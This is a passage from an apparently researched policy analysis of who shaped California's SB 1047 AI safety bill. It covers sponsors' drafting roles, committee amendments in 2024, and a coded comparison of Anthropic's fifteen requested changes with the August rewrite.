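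The group itself didn't claim to have invented the cluster. Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), its press release of 8 February, gives CalCompute the headline and treats the safety rules as secondary, yet it praises Wiener for "spearheading" the effort. Natalie Foster, president of the related Economic Security Project, didn't claim the idea either when she argued for reviving the cluster after the veto, in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025). She called public options "an old idea and a good one" and compared CalCompute to the Postal Service. An advocacy group that had thought of the cluster would probably have mentioned it. Alexander could still be right if Economic Security had spoken to Wiener before September 2023, but there is no public record of such a conversation.

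The group more likely contributed a section that attracted much less notice. It required developers who sold access to covered models, and companies that ran computing clusters, to publish a uniform price schedule, and it barred them from unlawful discrimination in price or access. Neither the press release for SB 294 nor TIME's report on that bill mentions pricing. Rules on price and access have little to do with catastrophic harm, but they suit an organisation that objects to the power of a few large technology companies. Economic Security highlighted "fair and transparent pricing" in its February release.

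Economic Security California Action's later programme also resembles the bill's pricing section. *Statement from Teri Olle on Proposals to Democratize AI* (2025) records that the group's director testified in April 2025 for a bill against algorithmic price fixing. The group's *Building a Tech Economy That Works for All Californians* (2026) combines public technology infrastructure with antitrust enforcement and an end to "surveillance pricing". Both documents are too late to be sources for the bill, and the group may have adopted the cause after sponsoring it. The only evidence linking the group to the pricing section is therefore the resemblance between them.

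### The Gray Swan charge

Gorrell published his charge that Hendrycks stood to profit from the bill through Gray Swan in the same week that the company launched publicly. Hendrycks answered that auditors under the bill would, like an accounting firm, check whether a developer had done what it promised, not whether its tests were any good. He also said he was only an adviser and had no part in any auditing work. Pirate Wires replied that auditors would need data from tools like Gray Swan's, and that the company's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". It also reported that Gray Swan had already won a British government contract worth about £129,000.

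The outlet had to correct its initial claim that the bill let the Frontier Model Division designate the auditors. The February version came close to this, since the Division would have set the standards for accrediting third parties to certify that developers followed its best practices. It also required developers to explain how their testing accounted for modifications by "third-party experts" trying to bring out dangerous abilities. That clause would arguably have helped a company selling safety tests more than the audits Gorrell wrote about would.

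After the article appeared, Hendrycks announced that he would divest from the company, as Ball reported. Alexander wrote that Hendrycks gave away about $20 million in AI company equity, presumably the same stake.

None of this helps establish who wrote the bill. A financial interest could have given Hendrycks a motive to influence the text, and that is a fair reason to ask him whether he did, but people with a motive don't always act on it or succeed. He could also have drafted the whole bill without any financial interest.

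### What each sponsor can claim

The evidence supports Gorrell's claim that the Action Fund "helped draft" the bill. Calvin said it did, and the Precision-Guided Podcast's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence* introduces Thomas Woodside, another member of the group's staff, as someone who worked on the bill. Gorrell's stronger claim, that the group wrote the bill "in all but name", is unproven, because no public document connects the group with a particular clause. If he means that the ideas came from the group, he is probably wrong, since Wiener had published most of them before he recruited sponsors. Hendrycks led the organisation and defended the bill in public, but nobody has produced evidence that he personally wrote any of it.

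Calvin said all three sponsors, including Economic Security, added detail. Economic Security may also have supplied the idea of uniform pricing, but it probably did not supply CalCompute. Encode Justice, the youth movement, has the least documented role. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, welcomed the "youth input embedded in this landmark bill" in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, but she did not name a provision that came from that input.

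No sponsor has published a dated request from before 7 February, so nobody can show that any of them asked for a provision and then got it. It is also uncertain how the text would have read without them. Wiener had an outline and was looking for help with the details, which other organisations, including ARC, could have given. The bill would probably still have existed, with the same main parts. But the test for exempting a model and the duties of the Frontier Model Division might well have been different, because those details were still missing when the sponsors arrived.

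## Who caused the changes made between February and July 2024?

Committee staff quoted in their analyses some of the requests that groups made after SB 1047's introduction, so readers can compare those requests with the eight amended versions that appeared between 20 March and 3 July. Many of the changes address a complaint that a group had put on record. But Wiener's office and the committees' staff chose the remedies, and they sometimes chose one that the complaining group would have disliked.

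### The Senate versions

Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) wrote that the committee had devised the new definition of artificial intelligence, added to the bill on 8 April, "with a variety of stakeholders, including the author". They did not name the other stakeholders.

The same staff quoted a coalition of trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, that objected to most of the bill's central concepts. The coalition said nobody could be certain which models were covered. It also said it was unclear what would count as a best practice under "covered guidance", the official standards and industry practices that developers had to follow. Staff largely agreed with both points, and Wiener promised to work on them.

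On 16 April, two weeks after the hearing, Wiener narrowed the covered guidance by removing practices that only academic and nonprofit experts recognised. The coalition had already complained, so it plausibly prompted this change. Staff might have raised the problem anyway, as they did with the bill's heavy use of the word "reasonable".

According to the digests on CalMatters, the 16 April version also added a requirement that developers sign their yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. The coalition can't have welcomed this change, which likely came from the Senate committee's staff. They had suggested that Wiener make all the bill's certificates consistent with the one due before training, which already carried that penalty. By June the Chamber was complaining about "potential criminal liability".

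The digests of 30 April and 16 May repeat the 16 April digest, so they don't show what Wiener, and then the Senate Appropriations Committee, changed in those two versions of the bill.

### The $100 million threshold

By 5 June, when Wiener amended the bill for its first Assembly hearing, the bill no longer included the looser second test for covered models, which relied on performance benchmarks. The computing test now also required the computing power to have cost more than $100 million at market prices.

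The $100 million figure came from the bill's supporters. Encode Justice had written by early April that models above the computing threshold "would cost at least $100 million to develop", and Wiener used the same number to answer critics who feared for startups. This was only an estimate, and as computing got cheaper, a startup might one day have trained a covered model for much less. The new condition guaranteed that models costing less than $100 million would not be covered. Worry about startups therefore probably caused the change, although none of the letters that staff quoted asked for a cost threshold.

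In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) saw a drawback in the dollar figure but left it unchanged. If training with 10^26 operations became cheap and such models turned out to be dangerous, the legislature would have to change the figure itself.

Dropping the benchmark test addressed part of the coalition's complaint about uncertainty, and Wiener had promised in April to make the definition clearer. But another clause in the 5 June text still directed developers to compare models on the benchmarks in a definition that no longer contained any.

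### What open-source developers and investors asked for

The early text required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which Senate staff described as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, "on all computers and storage devices". A developer who releases a model openly lets anyone download it, and can't switch off the copies on other people's computers.

The 5 June version limited the duty to machines controlled by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models released under licences that the developer did not grant case by case, which include most open licences. The Chamber conceded that recent amendments took "important steps in responding to the open-source community", but found the exceptions hard to interpret and too weak.

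Two weeks later the privacy committee's staff replaced the definition. A full shutdown now meant stopping a covered model's training, the model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the shutdown requirement did not cover copies outside the developer's control. This gave the Chamber clearer wording, but it had also wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable. The June text still required developers to put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harm from their models.

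The Chamber is a second-hand source for what open-source developers wanted. The June lists of supporters and opponents include no association of open-source developers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, is listed as supporting the bill if amended, but staff did not say which amendments it wanted.

The committee's file contains even less from investors. Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Y Combinator is among the listed opponents, despite their public campaigns. The number of opponents had grown from nine in April to nineteen, and two more organisations opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures are listed as supporters. The committee heard about the bill's effect on startups mainly from trade associations, so a researcher can't match a venture capital firm's own request with any change in these months.

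### What the privacy committee's staff changed in June

The Senate Judiciary staff had mostly made suggestions to Wiener. Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney, who prepared the analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set out a rewritten bill. The table lists six of the changes, the reasons Sharp and Tosney gave for them, and the closest earlier request to each that either committee's staff had quoted.

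| Change in June | Staff's reason | Closest earlier request |
|---|---|---|
| The Frontier Model Division may update the computing thresholds from 2027 | 10^26 might prove too high or too low, and the EU uses 10^25 | The Chamber's coalition had said the threshold would be obsolete within a year |
| A Board of Frontier Models supervises the Division | The Division's new powers call for accountability | None |
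| A "developer" is whoever trains the model | The old definition had loopholes | None |
| Developers are responsible for copies of their models | A developer could copy its own model and escape most duties | The Chamber of Progress had objected to special treatment for derivatives |
| Developers must not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | The old word, "refrain", might only mean trying not to | None |
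| Outside audits are mandatory from 2028 | None given | The Future of Life Institute had asked for them |

Staff drafted the new definition of "developer" to close a loophole. The 5 June text applied to anyone who created, owned or had responsibility for a model, but it exempted several kinds of business, including computing clusters. Staff asked whether OpenAI would escape the bill if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its next model. They then defined a developer as someone who trains a covered model from scratch or retrains one with enough computing power. Staff probably found the loophole without outside help, since a careful reader of the bill could have noticed it.

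The rule on copies matches a complaint from the Chamber of Progress only by coincidence. The group had argued that lighter rules for derivatives would entrench the largest companies, whose models others build on. Staff were instead worried that an original developer could move its model to other machines and claim the exemption, because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative even when the developer itself held it.

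Mandatory audits have a better-documented outside source. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had told the Senate committee that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It proposed audits by the Frontier Model Division or by auditors the Division certified. Senate staff thought independent audits might be "critical". The privacy committee's staff, who referred to the Senate analysis, then adopted the proposal for certified auditors.

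The source of the audit requirement matters for Gorrell's charge that Hendrycks stood to profit from audits. The public request that best matches the requirement came from the Institute, which was not one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener's 2023 outline had already mentioned audits, so the Institute didn't originate the idea.

The Institute's other requests were less successful. It asked Wiener to remove the $500 million minimum for damage from cyberattacks and from crimes committed by a model. The June text kept the minimum but added mass casualties as an alternative. The Institute also asked for property damage from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to count, and for limits on private donors to CalCompute. The July text included neither.

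### The limited duty exemption

The Chamber's clearest claim to have influenced the bill concerns the limited duty exemption, but the result was hardly a victory for the Chamber. The exemption began as the "positive safety determination", which freed developers from most of the bill's duties if they could rule out a hazardous capability, meaning an ability to enable catastrophic harm.

In the spring the Chamber's coalition called the safety determination a "catch-22" because a developer has to train a model to test it, but could not train it until it had made the determination. Senate staff rejected the argument. The bill required developers only to determine *whether* they could make the finding, and those who could not make it were free to train the model under a safety and security protocol. Staff expected that most developers would not be able to make the finding. The day after the hearing,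 CalChamber (2024) still described the bill as requiring a positive safety determination before training.

Wiener then softened the provision twice. On 16 April he gave it the new name and made it optional. By 5 June a developer needed only to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one.

The Chamber sent the Assembly nearly the same paragraph, updated with the new terms. Its argument was now weaker, because a developer could ignore the exemption and train under the protocol. But this time staff agreed that the bill put developers in "an impossible position" by having them assess a model before it existed. The committee removed the exemption, and every developer of a covered model now had to adopt a protocol and assess the model's risks.

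Staff quoted the Chamber's complaint when they explained the change, but the remedy can't be traced to the Chamber. The Chamber's objection was about timing, and the 5 June text already contained a second route to the exemption, in which a developer had to test the model after training and could claim the exemption based on the results. Staff could have met the objection by deleting only the first route, but they deleted both.

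They also wrote that because the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made "little sense" to exempt some of them. The Chamber's coalition had argued nearly the opposite in April, when it attacked the bill for equating a model's size with its risk.

Some people who took the risks seriously also criticized the change. In an added note, *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the removal for making the bill more costly without improving safety. Developers well behind the leaders probably lost the most, because under the 5 June text they could claim the exemption before training if their model would be weaker than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities.

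Nobody has shown who proposed abolition. Staff may have thought of it themselves. The idea could also have come from Wiener or the sponsors, since staff were in touch with them and reported what "the author and sponsors" had meant by a different clause. A researcher matching requests to changes would have to record that the committee accepted the Chamber's objection and then imposed the bill's full duties on every developer of a covered model.

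### Three changes without an explanation

Staff said their amendments "clarify and strengthen" the bill. The June text differs from the previous version in three important ways that staff did not explain, all of which could benefit large developers.

The first change concerns guidance. The bill had required developers to "implement all covered guidance", but the June text required them only to "consider" applicable guidance from the Division, NIST and other reputable standards bodies. This addresses much of the coalition's April complaint.

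Staff also removed a ban on training a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. They replaced it with a general duty to take reasonable measures against such risks. The analysis covers the tighter ban on releasing a dangerous model at some length but omits the removal of the training ban.

The third change moved the point at which responsibility passes to someone who retrains another developer's model. In the 5 June text, responsibility passed once the retraining used more than 25 per cent of the computing power used to train the original. The committee replaced that share with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations, which is lower than the old threshold for any original trained with more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, the threshold fell from 2.5 ×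 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, about an eighth as much. The developers of the largest models would therefore stop being responsible for other people's modifications after much less retraining.

No one requested the last change in the letters that staff quoted. A company may have requested it privately, or staff may have wanted a number that was easier to apply.

### Wiener's promises and the Assembly Judiciary Committee

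The privacy committee's staff recorded six commitments from Wiener in their analysis for the hearing of 18 June. Two of them involved the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which heard the bill on 2 July. The next day's text had fulfilled some of the promises:

| Promise recorded for 18 June | Position on 3 July |
|---|---|
| Restructure enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee | Wiener had replaced the whole section |
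| Expand whistleblower protections with the same committee | Done |
| Move CalCompute to the state's university system | Still in the Department of Technology |
| Flesh out the Board of Frontier Models | Same five seats as in June |
| Refine the exception for information that a model produces | Partly done |
| Bring terms into line with industry standards without changing the bill's overall effect | Several definitions reworded |

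The information exception was originally much broader and disregarded any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. Staff objected that this might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the maker could have picked up a knife instead. In June they limited the exception to harm from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere, but admitted that another AI system might have put the information there. The July text required a source "other than a covered model", which largely solved that problem.

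Some of the rewording changed what the bill covered. Under the June text, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted if it did enough damage and a covered model had caused or enabled it. Under the July text, an attack counted only if a model had provided "precise instructions" for it. Wiener proposed this change as a clarification, and the public record does not show who suggested it to him.

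The label "author's amendments" also tells us little about who caused the changes to enforcement. Assembly Judiciary staff, whose analysis is on CalMatters, had found the existing wording on punitive damages confusing. Wiener's replacement tied those damages to the Civil Code, listed the unlawful acts, and let the Labor Commissioner sue over violations of labour law. A court could order a shutdown or deletion only after harm or when a threat was imminent, but this limit did not apply to civil penalties.

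Staff printed their criticisms and Wiener's new section in the same document, so they and Wiener must have worked out the wording before the hearing. The hearing gave outsiders little chance to argue over clauses. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) opens with Ash Kalra, who chaired the hearing, allowing each side two main witnesses, with about two minutes for each witness.

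The whistleblower provisions, which staff labelled "Author/Committee amendments", have the clearest outside source of anything in the July text. In early June, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they covered illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet regulated. They also complained that confidentiality agreements kept them silent.

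Staff quoted the letter and concluded that the bill's protections should probably be broader. The amended text barred developers from using terms of employment to stop workers from telling the state about an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This applied even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. The employees had addressed their demands to AI companies and had not asked for an amendment to SB 1047. Still, there is a stronger case that they shaped this clause than that most of the organisations on the committee's lists shaped any part of the bill.

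## How much of the August 2024 rewrite came from Anthropic?

On 23 July 2024, while SB 1047 was waiting in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) sent a letter with a detailed list of proposed changes to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, and copied in Wiener. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, did not support it as it stood. The company promised to support the bill if the legislature made all of the changes, but did not commit to a position if it made only some.

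Anthropic accepted the bill's aim of preventing catastrophes but objected to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or court orders against a developer for breaking the bill's rules before any harm has occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best ways to make AI safe, so the state might well enforce the wrong ones. The company's leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic wanted developers to design and publish their own safety plans and tell the truth about them. Under its proposal, a developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability.

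On 15 August the committee approved the bill with amendments that moved partly in this direction. The official history attributes them to the committee, but Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes them to Wiener and explains the reasons for most of them.

### How request matching works

Request matching requires at least three texts: a dated letter (here, Anthropic's), the version of the bill that the letter's writer had read (3 July), and the next version (19 August). It also helps to check the final text, in case the Assembly reversed a change on the floor.

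The researcher first turns the letter into a list of changes that a bill could either contain or lack. Anthropic had already done most of this work by listing six main requests and nine "minor" ones as bullet points. For each request, the researcher checks the old version of the bill, because a request it already meets can't count as a success. The researcher then looks for the corresponding passage in the new version, which may have moved to another section. Finally, the researcher gives the request a code and copies out the words that justify the code, so that others can check the result.

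The coding rule should be fixed before the comparison begins. In the table below, "adopted" means the final text does everything Anthropic asked for, even if in different words. "Partly" means it does some of what Anthropic asked for, or a weaker version. "Not adopted" means it does none of it.

Some requests are easy to code. Anthropic asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both the July text and the final text have 72 hours, so the legislature did not adopt the request. Most of the others need more judgement, so ideally two people would code them separately and compare their answers.

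### The fifteen requests

The first six rows list the main requests. The second column follows Calvin's overview, and the third quotes or describes the California Legislature's final text.

| What Anthropic asked for | Announced on 15 August | What decides it in the final text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Civil penalties only for harm or imminent risk; simpler rules on injunctions | The main penalty requires harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety"; injunctions have no such limit | Partly |
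| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care" after a catastrophe | Yes | "The quality of a developer's safety and security protocol" is a relevant consideration | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and its section of the bill; let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Division removed, Board enlarged | The Board has nine members; the agency must "update" the thresholds | Partly |
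| Delete the section on uniform pricing | Yes | The section is gone | Adopted |
| Delete the checks on cloud customers | Not mentioned | Operators must still obtain "basic identifying information and business purpose" | Not adopted |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Not mentioned | Protection applies "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law" | Not adopted |
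| Expect less precision and reproducibility in testing plans | Specific tests recorded before release, not before training | The protocol needs only "a testing procedure"; details follow "as and when reasonably possible" | Adopted |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has finished its own tests | Not mentioned | The duty to assess a model exempts "training or reasonable evaluation" | Adopted |
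| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Yes | A "statement of compliance" replaces the certificate under penalty of perjury | Adopted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" and delete its catch-all clause | Not mentioned | "Other grave harms" remains, and the definition has no military exclusion | Not adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the state | Publication, with a copy to the Attorney General | Developers publish it, send the redacted copy to the Attorney General, and keep the full one while the model is available "plus five years" | Partly |
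| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors' duties narrowed | The ban on silencing staff still binds "a contractor or subcontractor of the developer" | Partly |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | A $10 million threshold | "exceeds ten million dollars", with no percentage | Partly |
| Replace deletion of a model with "full securing", meaning a few well-guarded copies | Deletion no longer named as a remedy | "Injunctive or declaratory relief", with nothing about securing | Partly |
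| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Not mentioned | "within 72 hours" | Not adopted |

### The difficult cases

The request that attracted the most attention was also the hardest to code. Under the July text, a developer could face the bill's main civil penalty for any violation, even if nobody had been harmed. The August text limited that penalty to violations that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent risk. On penalties, this was more lenient than Anthropic had asked for, because the company would have let the state act against a developer that published no protocol or lied about the one it had.

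On injunctions, the amendments went the other way. The California Legislature's July text allowed a court to issue an injunction only over a model that had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The marked-up version on CalMatters shows that sentence struck out. Calvin said the bill did not need its own test because California law already reserves injunctions for acts that threaten irreparable injury. Anthropic (2024) was less comfortable, and pointed out in its 21 August letter to Newsom that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm had occurred.

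The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, and a civil penalty required only harm or imminent risk, which could fall far short of a catastrophe. Silicon Republic therefore overstated the change when it reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue before a catastrophe.

Anthropic also wanted companies to decide what went into their protocols. The July text listed ten things that a protocol had to do, and the final text lists nine. The missing requirement, to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, moved to the records a developer must make before releasing a model.

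The request about the Frontier Model Division is hard to code for a different reason. Someone who read it simply as "abolish the Division" would code it as adopted, but Anthropic identified the Division by its section number, and that section survived without it. The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine, and the Government Operations Agency took over updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating audits. Anthropic had wanted the agency to be able only to raise the thresholds, so that the bill would cover fewer models over time. The final text lets the agency lower them as well, although the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that it could not change the dollar amounts.

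The "reasonable care" wording has a source older than Anthropic's comments on the bill, although its adoption looks like a clear success for the company. The July text required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk. The August text instead required reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, and required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol. Anthropic had criticised "reasonable assurance" as too prescriptive and had asked for courts to consider protocol quality.

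However, the July text already required the Division to draft jury instructions on whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to others. It also mentioned the quality of the developer's "investigation, documentation, evaluation, and management" of risks. Both phrases reappear in the August list of factors. Anthropic's letter might explain why these factors moved from proposed jury instructions into the law itself, but it was not the source of their wording.

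### The $10 million threshold

A matching number can mislead, as the threshold for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) shows. Under the July text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. Anthropic proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

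A covered model trained from scratch costs more than $100 million by definition, so 10 per cent of its cost is always more than $10 million. The $10 million in Anthropic's formula would therefore never have applied to such a model. If the original model cost $1 billion, the threshold would have been $100 million.

The August text kept the computing test and added the $10 million without the percentage. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so anyone who meets the computing test has already spent three times the new minimum. The $10 million would matter only if computing became about two-thirds cheaper or the agency lowered the computing threshold. Calvin presented it as a permanent minimum that no agency could alter, protecting open-source developers against the second possibility.

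At those prices, somebody fine-tuning a billion-dollar model would become a developer after spending $30 million under the bill, compared with $100 million under Anthropic's proposal. The legislature therefore used Anthropic's figure in a different rule.

### The smaller requests

Anthropic proposed that developers keep a copy of the protocol for five years. The final text requires them to keep it while the model is publicly available and for five years afterward. Developers no longer have to file the full document with the state, but they must send the Attorney General the redacted version and show the full one on request. This is close to what Anthropic wanted, and a generous coder could count it as adopted.

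Contractors no longer had to run their own complaints process or tell their workers about their rights, because the developer would do both. But they still could not prevent workers from going to the authorities or punish them for it. In August Anthropic listed "overly expansive whistleblower protections" among the issues that the legislature had not addressed, which suggests that the company gave the change for contractors little weight.

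The rewrite added an exception for federal contracts that is close to Anthropic's request about military and intelligence work. The safety duties don't apply where they "strictly conflict" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. Anthropic had wanted the definition of critical harm to exclude the government's lawful use of force, so that a company would not be liable for it. The exception would help with some contracts, but the definition still has no such exclusion.

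### Counting the result

Of the fifteen requests, the legislature adopted five, partly adopted six and did not adopt four. A common way to reduce this to one figure is to count each partial adoption as half, which gives (5 + 6 × ½) ÷ 15, or 53 per cent.

The figure depends on what counts as one request. Five of Anthropic's bullet points contain several changes that the legislature could have made separately. The one on the Division splits into requests to abolish the Division, repeal the rest of its section, and let the agency raise the thresholds. The one on protocols splits into requests about publication, the five-year copy, and filing with the state. Those on critical harm, fine-tuning and deletion split into two each. Counted this way, the five bullet points become twelve requests, and the total rises to 22. The legislature adopted five of the twelve, partly adopted two, and did not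 adopt the other five.

The figure also depends on how the coder treats doubtful cases. A generous coder could count the requests on the Division and on protocols as adopted, and the request on critical harm as partly adopted because of the federal contract exception. A strict coder could count the request on testing plans as only partly adopted, because outsiders must still be able to repeat the tests, and might also give no credit for the changes on contractors and deletion, since a court could presumably still order deletion under its general powers.

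| Way of counting | Fully adopted | Adopted at least in part | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen requests, as coded above | 33% | 73% | 53% |
| Compound requests split, making 22 | 45% | 64% | 55% |
| Fifteen requests, main ones counted twice | 33% | 71% | 52% |
| 22 requests, main ones counted twice | 43% | 63% | 53% |
| Fifteen requests, generous coder | 47% | 80% | 63% |
| Fifteen requests, strict coder | 27% | 60% | 43% |

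California gave Anthropic either about a quarter or four-fifths of what it asked for, depending on how one counts, and both figures are defensible. Giving the main requests more weight hardly changes the result, because Anthropic did about as well on those as on the others.

Among its main requests, Anthropic got all or part of what it wanted on enforcement, reasonable care and the Frontier Model Division, which were central to its argument. It also wanted to remove or narrow the rules on pricing, cloud customers and whistleblowers, which it considered unnecessary for preventing catastrophes, but it succeeded only on pricing.

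These percentages measure how much of Anthropic's letter went into the bill. Measuring how much of the rewrite matches the letter requires starting from the amendments. Calvin's overview describes nineteen, of which eleven correspond at least loosely to something in the letter. Some of these matches are generous. For example, the amendment on injunctions removed the mention of deletion but also removed the limit on pre-harm orders. The overview also omits several changes, including an important one about audits.

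### What Anthropic did not ask for

Some of the August changes made the bill stricter, and Anthropic had asked for none of these:

- Mandatory outside audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028.
- The Government Operations Agency would issue binding rules for audits, where the Division would only have offered guidance.
- Auditors could face civil penalties for misrepresentations in their reports.
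- Developers would have to publish redacted audit reports.
- The bill would cover a model that carried out a cyberattack itself. The July text mentioned only a model that gave "precise instructions" for one.
- The exception for publicly available information would apply only if an ordinary person could reasonably get at it. Calvin's example of what this would rule out was a model that combined obscure virology papers into a guide to making a biological weapon.

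Anthropic had not mentioned audits in its July letter, and on 21 August it complained that the agency could use the new rules to bring back some of the prescriptive enforcement that the amendments had removed. Calvin's overview explains the binding rules and the penalties but omits the earlier start date. Anthropic probably did not ask for that date.

Other changes that Anthropic had not requested helped developers or cloud companies. A harm now counted only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled it. Developers had to consider whether shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure. Cloud companies could avoid collecting personal information they did not otherwise need. Their maximum penalty for a first violation changed from a share of a model's training cost in the July text to $50,000.

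Wiener also kept two of the promises that committee staff had recorded in June. The amendments added detail about the Board, reserving seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and directed the planners of CalCompute to try to place it in the University of California. Calvin listed the CalCompute change among those that would help open-source developers and academics.

At least one effect of the amendments may have been an accident. The drafters added the $10 million condition to the definitions of both a new covered model and a "covered model derivative", a modified copy for which the original developer keeps some responsibility. Read literally, the bill now counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. On that reading, someone who removed a model's safeguards with $1,000 of fine-tuning would have produced neither a derivative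 nor a new covered model. Calvin didn't mention this effect, and it would be odd if the bill's supporters had wanted it.

A researcher who compared the August text only with the list of fifteen requests in Anthropic's letter would miss at least one match. Elsewhere in the letter, Anthropic complained in passing about the Labor Commissioner's enforcement powers, and the August text left only the Attorney General with the power to sue.

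### Who else had asked

Anthropic sent its letter late in the debate, after others had raised many of the same points. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected to possible criminal liability before Anthropic did, and Wiener had promised in June to restructure enforcement. Calvin attributed the August limit to "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement", without naming the stakeholders.

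The Division had many critics. Maginative (2024) reported a widespread worry that it would lack the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology, and Calvin mentioned complaints about "excessive institutional overhead". The Appropriations Committee may also have had a financial reason to remove the Division. According to the bill history on Plural, the committee placed SB 1047 on its suspense file on 7 August. The file holds bills with significant costs to the state until the committee decides which may proceed. Giving the work to an existing agency might have looked cheaper than creating a new office, although no public document shows that this was the committee's reason.

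Calvin was more specific about uniform pricing and said the objections had come from "startups and larger companies" worried about unintended consequences. Anthropic could be one of the larger companies, but evidently others objected too.

The change to testing plans recalls the Chamber coalition's complaint in the spring that judging a model before training it was a "catch-22". Anthropic made a narrower version of this point when it objected to specifying every test before months of training. It also used the term "catch-22", but about the July text's requirement that developers assess a model "before using" it, which Anthropic feared might stop outsiders from testing the model first.

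The idea of publishing protocols, found in both Anthropic's letter and the amended bill, may come from an international agreement. Anthropic pointed out in the letter that it and fifteen other companies had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. Some change was also needed because the Division had been abolished and developers could no longer file their protocols there.

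A few details point more clearly to Anthropic, including the five-year retention period for protocols. The July text already required cloud companies to keep their records, and developers to keep whistleblowers' disclosures, for seven years, and a drafter could have copied that number. The August text instead has five years, which Anthropic had proposed three weeks earlier. Five years is a common retention period, so the match is not proof, but it is better evidence than a general similarity in aims.

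The $10 million figure is also evidence of Anthropic's influence, because it appears in the company's letter but in none of the earlier requests that committee staff quoted. The exception for evaluating models is further evidence, because it solves an unusual problem that the company had described. The evidence for Anthropic's influence is therefore strongest on fairly small points. For the changes that most altered the bill, such as the removal of the Division and the limit on penalties, Anthropic was one of several critics who had objected to the earlier text.

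### What the parties said

Wiener acknowledged Anthropic's part but did not give it sole credit. In a 15 August statement, quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, he said the amendments "do not reflect 100% of the changes requested by Anthropic" but that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed". He believed the amendments addressed the main concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". The next day he credited feedback from AI developers, startups and academics. Calvin's overview refers to industry, academic and open-source stakeholders but does not name Anthropic.

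Wiener had reasons to credit both Anthropic and many other contributors. Naming a respected developer made the bill look workable to undecided legislators, and mentioning many contributors protected him from the charge that he had let one company write it. His statement is still good evidence that he accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, because he was in a position to know, but he did not say which ones.

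Anthropic judged the amended bill to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The half-credit score of 53 per cent is close to that, though Anthropic was assessing the bill as a whole, not counting requests. It told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It did not endorse the bill in the letter, which is consistent with what it had said in July about a bill that included only some of its amendments.

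Anthropic named three requests that the legislature had not addressed: the checks on cloud customers, the time allowed for reporting incidents, and the scope of whistleblower protection. The table also shows all three as unaddressed. The company did not mention the catch-all clause in the definition of critical harm or its proposal for "full securing", perhaps because it cared less about them.

Press accounts differ on whose influence led to the amendments. Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote*, which excerpts a TechCrunch report, attributed several of them to Anthropic "and other opponents". WebJosh's *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, a reposted news report, described them as concessions meant to appease critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. Both accounts could be accurate, since Wiener could have adopted Anthropic's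 wording to try to soften its competitors' opposition.

### The last amendments and the other companies

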